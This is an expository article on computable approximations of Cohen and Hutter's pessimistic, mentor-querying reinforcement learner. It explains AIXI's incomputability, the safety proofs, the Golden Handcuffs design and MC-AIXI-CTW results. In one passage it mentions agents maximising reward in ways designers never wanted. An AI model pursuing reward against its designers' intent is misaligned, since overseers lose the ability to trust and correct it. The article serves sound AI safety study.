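# Computable approximations of pessimistic and mentor-querying agents, and what small experiments with them show

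## The idealised agents and why they cannot be run

Pessimistic and mentor-querying agents are theoretical designs for reinforcement learners, programs that learn from experience how to collect reward. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst world it still considers plausible. A mentor-querying agent lets a mentor choose the action when the agent is unsure. The mentor may be a human or a policy with a known safe record. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines the two ideas and proves that the resulting agent, if made pessimistic enough, will probably never cause a catastrophe that its mentor would avoid. This holds even if nobody has told the agent what counts as a catastrophe.

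No computer can run the agent, because it reasons over an enormous collection of possible worlds, which in the most ambitious version consists of all computable ones. Smaller, cruder approximations can be run, and how much of the proof applies to them depends on what replaces each part of the original.

### Agents, histories and beliefs

At each time step, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule for picking the next action given the history. A world-model is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action.

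Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that there are finitely many states and that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Much of it also assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Cohen and Hutter drop both assumptions, because an agent in a complicated world hardly ever sees the same state twice, and some mistakes lead to traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover the reward it has lost.

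The agent prefers reward sooner rather than later. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each later reward, and the value of a policy in a given world-model is

V = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of (reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after, and so on).

The factor in front just keeps the value between 0 and 1.

The agent doesn't know which world-model is true, so it starts with a class of models, gives each some prior weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two models start with equal weight, and one assigned probability 0.9 to the latest observation while the other assigned 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. After three such observations, the better model holds about 96% of the weight.

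### AIXI and the universal mixture

Which models belong in the class? Marcus Hutter's answer in 2000 was, roughly, everything a computer could simulate. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* took Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which covers passive observers, and extended it to agents that act. The resulting agent now goes by the name AIXI. It predicts with the universal mixture, a weighted average over the whole class:

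ξ(observations and rewards, given actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations and rewards, given actions).

Here ν runs over the world-models, and w(ν) is the prior weight of each. In the usual version, w(ν) = 2^(−ℓ(ν)), where ℓ(ν) is the length in bits of the model's description, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ.

AIXI is the best possible agent only in a fairly narrow sense. No agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with these weights, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that other agents can beat AIXI in particular worlds.

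Most guarantees for Bayesian agents require realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the model class. This assumption is very mild when the class contains every computable environment, which makes such a broad class attractive for proving theorems.

No algorithm can compute ξ. The prior weight of a string of data depends on all the programs that output it, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the string or loop forever. Running every program and adding up the weights of those that have printed the string so far gives a total that rises towards the true weight, but nobody can tell how much is missing. Predictions are harder still to approximate, because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so an estimate of it can rise or fall as the programs run.

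*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that AIXI is incomputable. If a program could compute AIXI's every action, there would be a computable environment that runs this program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so it is in AIXI's class and has positive prior weight. As AIXI acts in this environment, it learns to predict rewards of 0, so the value it expects sinks towards 0. But deviating always has an expected value of at least the environment's prior weight, which doesn't shrink. AIXI should therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it was already following the optimal policy.

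Leike and Hutter also show that a version of AIXI that only has to choose nearly optimal actions is limit computable, meaning that a program exists whose provisional answer eventually becomes right and stays right, but nobody can tell when that has happened. Another option is to cap the resources. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, constructs a variant that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and program length l, with a computation time of order t × 2^l. Even for programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is more than 10^30.

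Every computable approximation of the universal mixture completely rules out some computable world, so it differs from the mixture by more than a little noise. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows this with an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each position, the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss and gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero. Neth adds that two different approximations can rule out different worlds, and may then disagree forever on the same evidence. Realizability is therefore no longer a mild assumption for an agent that can be run, because it depends on the particular class its builder chose.

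AIXI would not be a safe agent even if it could be run. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe three problems in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. AIXI explores only while its prior makes exploring look worthwhile, so it may stop too early to learn the best policy. An agent that is guaranteed to eventually learn the best policy has to try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. An agent that does find the reward-maximising policy may maximise reward in a way its designers never wanted. Pessimism and the mentor are meant to address these problems.

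### How the pessimistic agent decides

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps a posterior over world-models, as AIXI does, but considers only a plausible set of them. To form this set, it adds models in order of decreasing posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a number β. With β at 0.95, the set contains just enough of the top models to cover more than 95% of the agent's belief.

Next, the agent scores each policy π by its lowest value V(π, ν) across all plausible models ν, and picks the policy with the highest score.

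An invented example shows what β does. A delivery robot can take a shortcut or a familiar route, and it has four world-models left.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of shortcut | Value of familiar route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent takes the shortcut, because its average value across the models is 0.785, compared with 0.57 for the familiar route. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 considers only models A and B. It also takes the shortcut, whose worst case is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the familiar route. At β = 0.9 the agent also considers model C, in which the shortcut is worth nothing, so it switches to the familiar route. At β = 0.97 it considers all four models, both routes have a worst case of 0, and the agent has no acceptable plan of its own.

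That last situation is where the mentor has to step in, though it isn't the only time the mentor acts. The agent also keeps a second posterior, over mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following. It updates this one only on steps where the mentor actually chose the action. At every step it then does the following:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with probability equal to its posterior weight, and computes X, the value of that mentor-model in that world-model.
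2. It computes Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
3. It draws a fresh random number Z, always positive, which must have some chance of falling arbitrarily close to 0 and some chance of exceeding 1. A uniform draw between 0 and 2 will do.
4. It defers to the mentor if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Otherwise it acts on its own pessimistic policy.

For the robot with β = 0.9, Y is 0.6. If the robot draws model A and a mentor-model that takes the shortcut, X is 0.9 and it defers whenever Z is below 0.3, which has a 15% chance under the uniform draw. If it draws a mentor-model that takes the familiar route, X never exceeds 0.6, so the comparison never leads to a query.

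The two conditions serve different purposes. Comparing X with Y + Z lets the agent explore by calling on the mentor when the mentor might know of something much better. The safety proof uses the test for Y = 0. Because both conditions lead to the same action, someone building a simplified agent could keep the first and drop the second without noticing that the safety proof no longer applies.

### The guarantees and what they rest on

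The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w(μ)),

the agent never takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. Either the mentor takes it or nobody does. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The constant c compares that weight with the prior weight of a doctored copy of μ, a model that matches the truth until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after. The proof works by keeping this copy in the plausible set, where it makes causing E look worthless.

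Multiplying out the denominator leaves only the prior weight of the doctored copy, which gives a sense of how much pessimism the theorem requires. If the copy starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers want the chance of failure below 1%, β has to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest easing this requirement by letting the mentor act for a long initial period and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, since the true environment may hold a lot of weight by then.

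The theorem requires both the true environment and its doctored copy to be in the model class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by defining the class as all world-models that a program can simulate within certain time and memory limits, and by restricting E to events that a program can check for within matching limits. Designers don't have to write E down, but they do have to trust the mentor, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between good and bad events, so an agent that avoids unprecedented disasters will tend to avoid unprecedented successes too.

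With probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is in the long run at least that of the mentor's policy. This performance result requires the true environment to be in the class of world-models and the mentor's true policy to be in the class of mentor-models, each with positive prior weight. The rewards the agent actually receives must also stay above some fixed positive number, so that the Y = 0 condition occurs only finitely often. The safety proof doesn't use the class of mentor-models, so an agent with an inaccurate model of its mentor could in principle lose the performance guarantee but keep the safety guarantee.

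The comparison with the mentor measures the values of both policies from the agent's actual history. If the agent has already fallen into a trap, the mentor's policy would also do badly from there, so the agent easily matches it.

Whether the agent does better than its mentor depends on the problem. Cohen and Hutter prove that it does in a toy problem where heads pays 1, tails pays 1/2, and the mentor picks by flipping a fair coin. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however high β is. They have no proof for human mentors in complicated worlds, only informal arguments. The main one is that people miss many patterns in their surroundings that a careful reasoner could be 99% sure of, which seems plausible to me.

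The last guarantee is that the probability of querying the mentor goes to 0, again with probability 1 and on the same assumptions as the performance result. Neither result includes a rate of convergence. A probability can shrink to 0 so slowly that the total number of queries grows without bound, and with β as close to 1 as the safety theorem may require, the mentor could make most of the decisions for as long as anyone runs the agent.

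Ebtekar and Cohen improve on this with a simpler design, the Golden Handcuffs agent, which has no plausible set. It maximises ordinary expected reward under the universal mixture, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L, while the true rewards stay between 0 and 1. An agent used to good rewards therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random, with decreasing frequency. Unlike the earlier agent, it has a known rate of convergence to mentor-level performance. Over the first T steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows roughly as T to the power 2/3.

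The safety theorem guarantees that the agent is never the first to trigger an event only if L is at least a constant times 2 to the power of the event's description length in bits. For a 30-bit event, ignoring the constant, L is about a billion. With γ = 0.99 and a prior weight of one in a million on the truth, the bound on the expected number of safety handovers is then about 1.5 trillion steps. The real number could be far lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out the agent relying on the mentor for a very long time. The first limitation Ebtekar and Cohen list is that the agent is not computable, and they leave computable approximations to future work.

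### The parts that need replacing

Restricting the 2020 agent to models that a computer can evaluate exactly removes the incomputability. Cohen and Hutter give an explicit algorithm for a nearly optimal version, but they say it is tractable only when the model class is very simple. Anyone who wants to run a version of the agent has to replace four of its parts.

1. The model class. The original holds every world-model within some limit on computation. A substitute might be a short hand-written list, a handful of trained neural networks, or the family of predictors that context-tree weighting can average over efficiently. Whatever it is, the safety theorem needs it to contain both the truth and the doctored copies of the truth, and a short list can easily contain the first without the second.

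2. The posterior. Rescaling the weights means dividing by a sum over infinitely many models. The algorithm gets round this by keeping track of how much prior weight it has not yet examined, and it stops once the models it has examined are certain to cover β. Every model it examines still has to supply a probability for each step of the history. Practical systems often use an ensemble instead, a small number of separately trained models whose disagreement stands in for uncertainty.

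3. The worst-case planner. The algorithm examines every possible future up to a fixed horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Given four actions, two observations and two rewards, that makes more than 10^552 futures. The algorithm also takes the minimum over models afresh at each step, whereas the definition of the agent fixes one worst model for the whole future, and the two can come apart. Imagine one model that pays 0 and then 1, and another that pays 1 and then 0, whatever the agent does. Either model on its own pays 1 in total, but a planner that picks the worse model at each step expects nothing. So even the official algorithm can be more pessimistic than the agent it approximates.

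4. The query rule. Computing X takes a posterior over mentor-models and another sum over all those futures. The test for Y = 0 causes a different sort of trouble. An exact zero makes sense in a proof, but a value estimated from samples or by a neural network will hardly ever be exactly zero, so a builder has to choose some threshold below which the agent asks for help. The proof gives no guidance on where to put it.

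## Why the safety guarantee holds when a finite model class contains the truth

The safety proof for the pessimistic agent only needs a model class that gives positive prior weight to the true environment and to the right doctored copy of it, so a class of two models can be enough. The universal mixture also contains every computable world and gives simpler worlds more prior weight, but the proof uses neither property. It first shows that the posterior weight of the true environment is unlikely to fall very low, and then works out what the agent does as long as it doesn't.

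### How far the weight of the truth can fall

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a short version of the first step that works for any finite or countable class. Let w be the current weight of the true environment μ. When a new observation x arrives (counting the reward as part of it), Bayes' rule turns w into

w × μ(x) / ξ(x).

Here μ(x) is the probability μ gave x, and ξ(x) is now the weighted average of the probabilities given by the models in the class. So w falls whenever x was less likely under the truth than under the average. Such observations happen by chance, and a long run of them could reduce w substantially.

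To see how much, follow 1/w instead of w. After observing x, it becomes (1/w) × ξ(x) / μ(x). Since μ is the true environment, x turns up with probability μ(x), so the expected new value of 1/w is

Σ μ(x) × (1/w) × ξ(x) / μ(x) = (1/w) × Σ ξ(x) ≤ 1/w,

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under μ. The μ(x) terms cancel, and the probabilities ξ(x) can't add up to more than 1. So 1/w never rises on average. Probability theorists call such a process a supermartingale, or a martingale if its average stays exactly level.

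For example, suppose there are two models with weight 0.5 each. The true model gives a light an 80% chance of coming on and the other model gives it 40%, so the average is 60%. If the light comes on, the true model's weight w rises to 0.667 and 1/w falls from 2 to 1.5. If it stays off, w falls to 0.25 and 1/w rises to 4. The expected value of 1/w is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before.

Cohen and Hutter treat 1/w as a martingale, so its expected value stays constant. Bengio and colleagues claim only that its expected value does not increase, because a rival model may give some probability to observations that the true model rules out. If two models start with equal weight, and the true one gives a 100% chance that a light will come on while the rival gives 50%, 1/w falls from 2 to 1.5 when the light comes on. The rest of the proof works either way.

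This part of the proof holds however the agent chooses its actions, even if it plans badly with the posterior. Each world-model predicts the next observation given the action, so the calculation is the same whichever action the agent takes, and Cohen and Hutter state the resulting bound for all policies. The observations don't have to be independent of each other either.

The proof next uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a process is never negative, starts at W and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a higher level L is at most W/L. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. Someone buys a share at W and sells it as soon as the price reaches L. If the price reached L with probability greater than W/L, this plan would make money on average, which is impossible when the price never rises on average.

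For the agent, 1/w starts at 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the truth. If L = 1/(δ × w(μ)), where δ is the chance of failure the designers will accept, then the probability that 1/w ever reaches L is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior weight. This bound covers the agent's entire life, so the risk doesn't build up from step to step.

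### Choosing β

The plausible set holds more than β of the total weight, so the models outside it together hold less than 1 − β. If β is above 1 − δ × w(μ), their total is less than δ × w(μ). The true model can't be among them while it has at least that much weight, even if it is the least likely model in the class. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model never leaves the plausible set.

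The designers don't know which model is true, so they don't know w(μ). If the class is finite, they can use its smallest prior weight instead. With N equally weighted models, any β above 1 − δ/N is high enough, whichever model is true. This doesn't work with an infinite class, because the prior weights must sum to 1 and so get arbitrarily close to 0. No β below 1 is then high enough for every model, so the designers have to guess the true model's weight.

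### Two models and a risky arm

A made-up example illustrates what the formula requires. An agent can repeatedly pull either a risky arm or a safe arm. In model A, which has weight 0.9, the risky arm always gives a reward of 1. In model B, which has weight 0.1, the risky arm is fatal, so the agent gets a reward of 0 from then on. The safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 in both models.

An ordinary Bayesian agent pulls the risky arm, which is worth 0.9 on average. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 also pulls it, because model A alone covers more than 85% of the weight. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to include model B, which lowers the risky arm's worst case to 0, so the agent pulls the safe arm.

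Now suppose B is true, its prior weight is 0.1, and the designers accept a failure probability of δ = 0.05. The guarantee requires β above 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.995, although 0.95 was enough to make the agent choose the safe arm. This is higher than necessary if the agent never learns anything that bears on A and B, because the weights stay fixed and any β from 0.9 upwards keeps the agent away from the fatal arm forever.

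The extra caution protects against misleading evidence. Suppose the agent reads a gauge before choosing. The gauge always shows "clear" under model A, but only 5% of the time under model B. If B is true and the gauge happens to show "clear", B's weight drops from 0.1 to about 0.0055 and A's rises to about 0.9945. An agent with β = 0.95, or even 0.99, then drops B and pulls the fatal arm, while an agent with β = 0.995 only just keeps B in its plausible set. Bengio and colleagues use this kind of two-model construction to show that their bound is tight, so no general lower bound on the true model's weight could be noticeably higher.

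If A is true, how much reward the agent loses by being cautious depends on what it can learn. A second, independent "clear" reading would push B's weight below 0.0003, and even the agent with β = 0.995 would then drop B and start collecting 1 per step. Without a gauge, the agent stays with the safe arm until the mentor tries the risky one. The query rule gives the mentor chances to do so. If the agent draws model A and a mentor-model that always pulls the risky arm, X is 1 and Y is 0.5, so with Z uniform between 0 and 2 the agent defers a quarter of the time. Once the mentor has pulled the risky arm and collected its reward, B is ruled out. But if B is true, the mentor's pull is fatal, and the theorem does not protect against that.

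### Why the class also needs doctored copies

When B was true, keeping the truth in the plausible set was enough, because the risky arm had no value in the true model. But many disasters don't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the risky arm always gives a reward of 1, but pulling it also floods the flat downstairs. The true model then assigns the arm its full value, so keeping that model in the plausible set does nothing to stop the agent from pulling it.

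Cohen and Hutter need the doctored copy of the truth because, until the event E happens, it gives the same probability as the truth to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor, and their ratio stays fixed. If the truth keeps at least δ times its prior weight, the copy also keeps at least δ times its own. Setting β above 1 − δw, where w is the copy's prior weight, then keeps the copy in the plausible set until E happens.

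Any plan whose next action would cause E is worth 0 in the copy, so its worst-case value is 0 too. If some other plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If no plan does, then Y = 0 and the agent defers to the mentor. Either way, the agent doesn't take an action that would cause E.

In the example without a gauge, model B is a doctored copy of model A, with the reward switched off after anyone pulls the risky arm. So an agent with β above 0.995 won't be the first to pull that arm, whether or not the pull would be fatal.

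The argument only covers the agent's next action, so the agent could still work its way into a position where every available action causes E. Its worst-case value would then be 0 and it would call the mentor, who would have no way to avoid E. The theorem would still hold, since the mentor took the final action. Cohen and Hutter also prove a corollary that avoids this problem. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action its mentor would never take goes to 0, provided a program can check for such actions within the limits on the class. The agent can always avoid these actions, because in every situation there is at least one action the mentor might take.

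Cohen and Hutter note that their theorem holds for any class that contains each model and its doctored copies for all the events of interest. Their own class of programs has this property automatically, but someone who writes a finite class by hand has to add the copies. With ten candidate worlds and nine events, that makes 100 models. If the models have equal weights and δ is 0.05, β has to be above 0.9995.

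That is still a manageable number. I think having to list the nine events is the larger loss, because much of the appeal of the original theorem was that nobody had to describe the catastrophe in advance. A builder could instead include every program up to some length. This automatically includes the copies, as long as the truth and the check for the event fit within the limit, but each extra bit of length roughly doubles the number of programs.

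Statisticians use the same lemma without having to choose β. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, keep every hypothesis whose current weight is more than a fraction δ of its prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth is always among them, however often the statistician looks at the data. In one demonstration, they draw from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls, and after 61 draws they can conclude with 95% confidence that most are green. The method remains valid with a badly chosen prior, but it then takes longer to rule out hypotheses.

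If a pessimistic agent built its plausible set this way, its designers wouldn't need to know the prior weight of the truth. But a doctored copy of the truth would stay in the set whenever the truth did, however small the copy's prior, until the copy's event happened. The agent would be as wary of the most far-fetched event as of the most plausible one. With a rich class of events, it might hardly ever act on its own. The β rule avoids some of this caution by ignoring models with very little weight.

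### Value, queries and the prior weight of the truth

The performance results for the 2020 agent rest on the same lemma. With probability 1, the weights of the true environment and the true mentor-model both stay above some positive number forever. Cohen and Hutter use this to show that all the models in the plausible set eventually predict accurately what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour, because any model that keeps predicting something different from the truth loses its weight in the limit. For an infinite class, they also have to show that the weight doesn't keep shifting to ever more obscure models. This step is unnecessary for a finite class because it has only finitely many models among which the weight can shift.

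This still gives no rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in fully general environments, apart from bounds on errors in predicting what happens under the agent's own policy. They add that traps make it impossible to bound the total reward an agent loses through learning. Finite classes can contain traps too, but a less demanding measure of performance can be bounded for them. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) counts the steps on which an agent's policy is noticeably worse than the best policy available from its current position. It gives an algorithm for which, with high probability, this number grows no faster than about N × log² N, where N is the number of models. Infinite classes generally have no finite bound, unless finitely many models can approximate the entire class.

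Their algorithm gets its rate by exploring, which makes it unsuitable as a safe agent. Whenever two plausible models disagree enough about the value of some policy, it picks the policy on which they disagree most and follows it for a fixed number of steps. It discards a model once the rewards collected over many such rounds differ too much from the model's predictions. In the two-arm example without a gauge, it would pull the risky arm straight away. If that killed the agent, the algorithm would count as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better. The constants are also huge. With two models, γ = 0.9, and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem allows more than 300 billion rounds of exploration.

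The closest thing to a rate for a cautious agent comes from imitation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that ignores rewards and only tries to act as its mentor would. It takes the most likely mentor-models, gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and uses the leftover probability to query the mentor. A model counts as one of the most likely if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the likelier models. By the same argument as before, the true mentor policy always stays among them with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. The query bound is

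expected sum of (query probability)³ ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³.

For a failure probability of δ, α must be δ × w, so the bound grows as 1/w⁴. The table applies this to two actions and δ = 0.05. The β column is for the pessimistic agent, where w is the prior weight of the true environment, and the last column is for the imitator.

| Prior weight of the truth | β must be above | Bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities |
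|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ten equally weighted models) | 0.995 | 4 × 10⁹ |
| 0.001 (a thousand equally weighted models) | 0.99995 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| One in a billion (roughly a 30-bit program) | 0.99999999995 | 4 × 10⁴¹ |

Even the first row allows around 4 trillion steps with a query probability above 10%, so these numbers aren't useful as forecasts. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. Still, comparing the rows shows why the class matters so much. For an agent that predicts with the full mixture, the total prediction error typically grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, which is about 2 in the first row and 21 in the last. Bounds for methods that rely on the single most likely model tend to grow with 1/w itself, and Cohen and colleagues place their method closer to these. So spreading the prior over all computable worlds adds fairly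 little to a predictor's total error, but it may make a cautious agent query its mentor far more often.

A finite class helps only by giving the true model more prior weight. A uniform prior over a billion programs is no better than the last row, and a very simple true model could have more weight in the universal mixture than in a long list. Shortening the list helps only if the true model stays on it, because otherwise that model has zero weight and the argument fails.

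A small prior weight on the truth can delay the agent much less when the evidence is good. Suppose each observation halves the odds against the truth. An agent that starts with ten equally weighted models and β = 0.995 needs 11 observations before the truth is the only model left in its plausible set. With a prior weight of one in a billion and the matching β, it needs 65. This fits Cohen's expectation, in a post about the 2020 agent, that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. It is also why the initial period of mentor-led training that Cohen and Hutter suggest can help so much. Cohen and colleagues describe the bad case, in which nearly all the models agree with the truth and only one makes a mistake at each step, so the weight of the truth rises very slowly.

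Training by the mentor can raise the weight of the true environment almost to 1 if the rival models make different predictions, but it can't change the ratio between the weights of the true environment and its doctored copy, because the two make the same predictions until E happens. In a universal class, if E takes 30 bits to describe, the copy has roughly a billionth of the weight of the true environment. The safety theorem therefore still needs a β of about ten nines (0.9999999999), however long the mentor trains the agent. The builder of a finite class can instead give the copy the same prior weight as the true environment.

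## Context-tree weighting with Monte Carlo planning

The finite classes in the previous section held at most about a hundred models. Context-tree weighting (CTW) is an algorithm that quickly computes an exact average over a class far too large to list. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) combined CTW with a planner that samples possible futures. The result, MC-AIXI-CTW, was the first approximation of AIXI that could handle more than tiny problems on an ordinary workstation.

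MC-AIXI-CTW maximises expected reward, has no mentor and never considers a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a pessimistic agent built on context trees, so we can only reason about how much of the safety guarantee such an agent would keep. MC-AIXI-CTW is still the natural starting point for building one, because its model class, posterior and planner all run on a real computer.

### Averaging over context trees

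CTW predicts a sequence of bits, one at a time. Each of its models is a tree, which assumes that the next bit depends only on a few of the most recent ones. To make a prediction, the model starts at the root and follows the branch for the last bit, then the bit before that, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Leaves can lie at different depths, so a tree might use only the last bit when that bit is a 1, but the last three when it is a 0.

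Each leaf learns its probability from data with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator. If a zeros and b ones have followed the leaf's context so far, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

A new leaf therefore gives 1/2, and a leaf that has seen two zeros gives 1/6. Bayes' rule gives the same formula for a coin of unknown bias, with a prior that somewhat favours very biased coins.

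CTW also gives smaller trees more prior weight. It encodes each tree as a string of bits, with a 1 for every branching point and a 0 for every leaf above the maximum depth. Each extra bit halves the weight. There are 2 possible trees when the maximum depth is 1, 26 when it is 3, 458,330 when it is 5 and about 10^181 when it is 10.

To avoid going through them one by one, CTW keeps a single full tree with counts of zeros and ones at every node. It then computes a weighted probability P(s) for each node s, working up from the bottom:

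P(s) = ½ × KT(s) + ½ × P(s0) × P(s1).

KT(s) is the probability that a single KT estimator would assign to all the bits that followed context s, and s0 and s1 are the node's two children. At the maximum depth, P(s) is KT(s). The first term covers the trees that stop at s, and the second covers those that branch there. Multiplying P(s0) by P(s1) accounts for every pairing of a subtree on one side with a subtree on the other. At the root, P equals the exact Bayesian mixture over all the trees.

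In an invented example with a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, one that uses no past bits and one that uses the previous bit. Each has a prior weight of 1/2. Suppose the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 arrive, preceded by a 1.

- The memoryless tree gives the four bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8, which multiply to 3/128.
- The tree with one bit of memory has two leaves. A 0 followed each 1, and a 1 followed each 0, so each leaf gives its two bits a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Together that makes 9/64.

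The mixture is ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 9/64 = 21/256. Dividing each tree's share by this total gives posterior weights of 1/7 for the memoryless tree and 6/7 for the other. The probability that the next bit is 0 is then 1/7 × 1/2 + 6/7 × 5/6 = 11/14.

A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, so CTW with maximum depth D updates D + 1 nodes. Handling each tree separately would take on the order of 2^(2^D) steps.

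### From predictor to agent

To use CTW in an agent, Veness and colleagues encode actions, observations and rewards as bits. The action bits serve only as context, since the agent doesn't need to predict its own choices. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier version of the agent that used a single context tree. The final version has a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward. In its largest test problem, the observation and reward took up 24 bits and each tree used at least the previous 96 bits as context, so each time step required updating about 2,600 nodes.

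Veness and colleagues prove that this predictor learns quickly in worlds where the next observation and reward depend on a bounded stretch of recent history, in a way that doesn't change over time. If the trees are deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. To show that the agent collects nearly as much reward as possible in the long run, they also have to assume that it can recover from every mistake. That assumption rules out traps, which are the main reason for wanting a pessimistic agent. Even with it, they say the argument isn't completely rigorous for the agent they built.

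The planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and samples the promising branches more often. It generalises an algorithm called UCT. Each simulation works as follows:

1. Starting from the real history, the planner moves through the tree of futures it has already simulated. At each decision it picks the action with the highest score, which is the average reward from earlier simulations (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) plus C × √(log T / Tₐ). Here T counts the visits to this point, Tₐ counts how often the planner has tried the action there, and C is a constant.
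2. After each action, it draws an observation and a reward from the CTW mixture, and CTW updates its counts as if they were real.
3. When it reaches a new point, it adds that point to the tree and picks random actions until it reaches a fixed horizon.
4. It includes the total reward in the average at every point it passed through, then restores CTW's original counts.

The second part of the score is larger for actions the planner has tried less often. Say the planner has tried one action 80 times with an average of 0.6 and another 20 times with an average of 0.4. With C = √2, their scores are 0.94 and 1.08, so it tries the second action next.

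Because CTW keeps learning during a simulation, the plan accounts for what the agent would find out along the way. With unlimited simulations, the averages converge to the exact values for the chosen horizon. But Veness and colleagues only had enough computing power for horizons of 2 to 12 steps, which were too short for the agent to see most of the benefits of exploring. So they made it take random actions during training, very often at first and then less and less.

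### Scores and budgets

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems. It reached optimal or nearly optimal performance on eight of them with the resources below, on a machine with two quad-core 2.53 GHz processors. To measure performance, they switched off exploration and averaged the reward over 5,000 steps. The last column gives the score when a simpler planner replaces the tree search. This planner tries each first action many times, follows it with random actions, and picks the first action with the best average.

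| Problem | Training steps | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward per step | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
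| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Kuhn poker is a three-card game in which the best possible average reward against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In Tiger, the agent can listen or open one of two doors. One door hides gold, which gives a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent can only hear the tiger while sitting and must stand up before opening a door, so it needs a longer plan. This is the only problem where tree search made a dramatic difference. Veness and colleagues suspect that in most of their problems, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

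The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 states, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. On every problem with published comparisons, MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ.

None of the nine problems contains a trap, and the training method would be dangerous in a world that had one, because it relies on random actions. With the published settings for Tiger, the agent takes about 9,000 random actions in its first 25,000 steps. Roughly a third of these open the tiger's door, so the agent meets the tiger about 3,000 times. A mentor is supposed to make this kind of exploration unnecessary.

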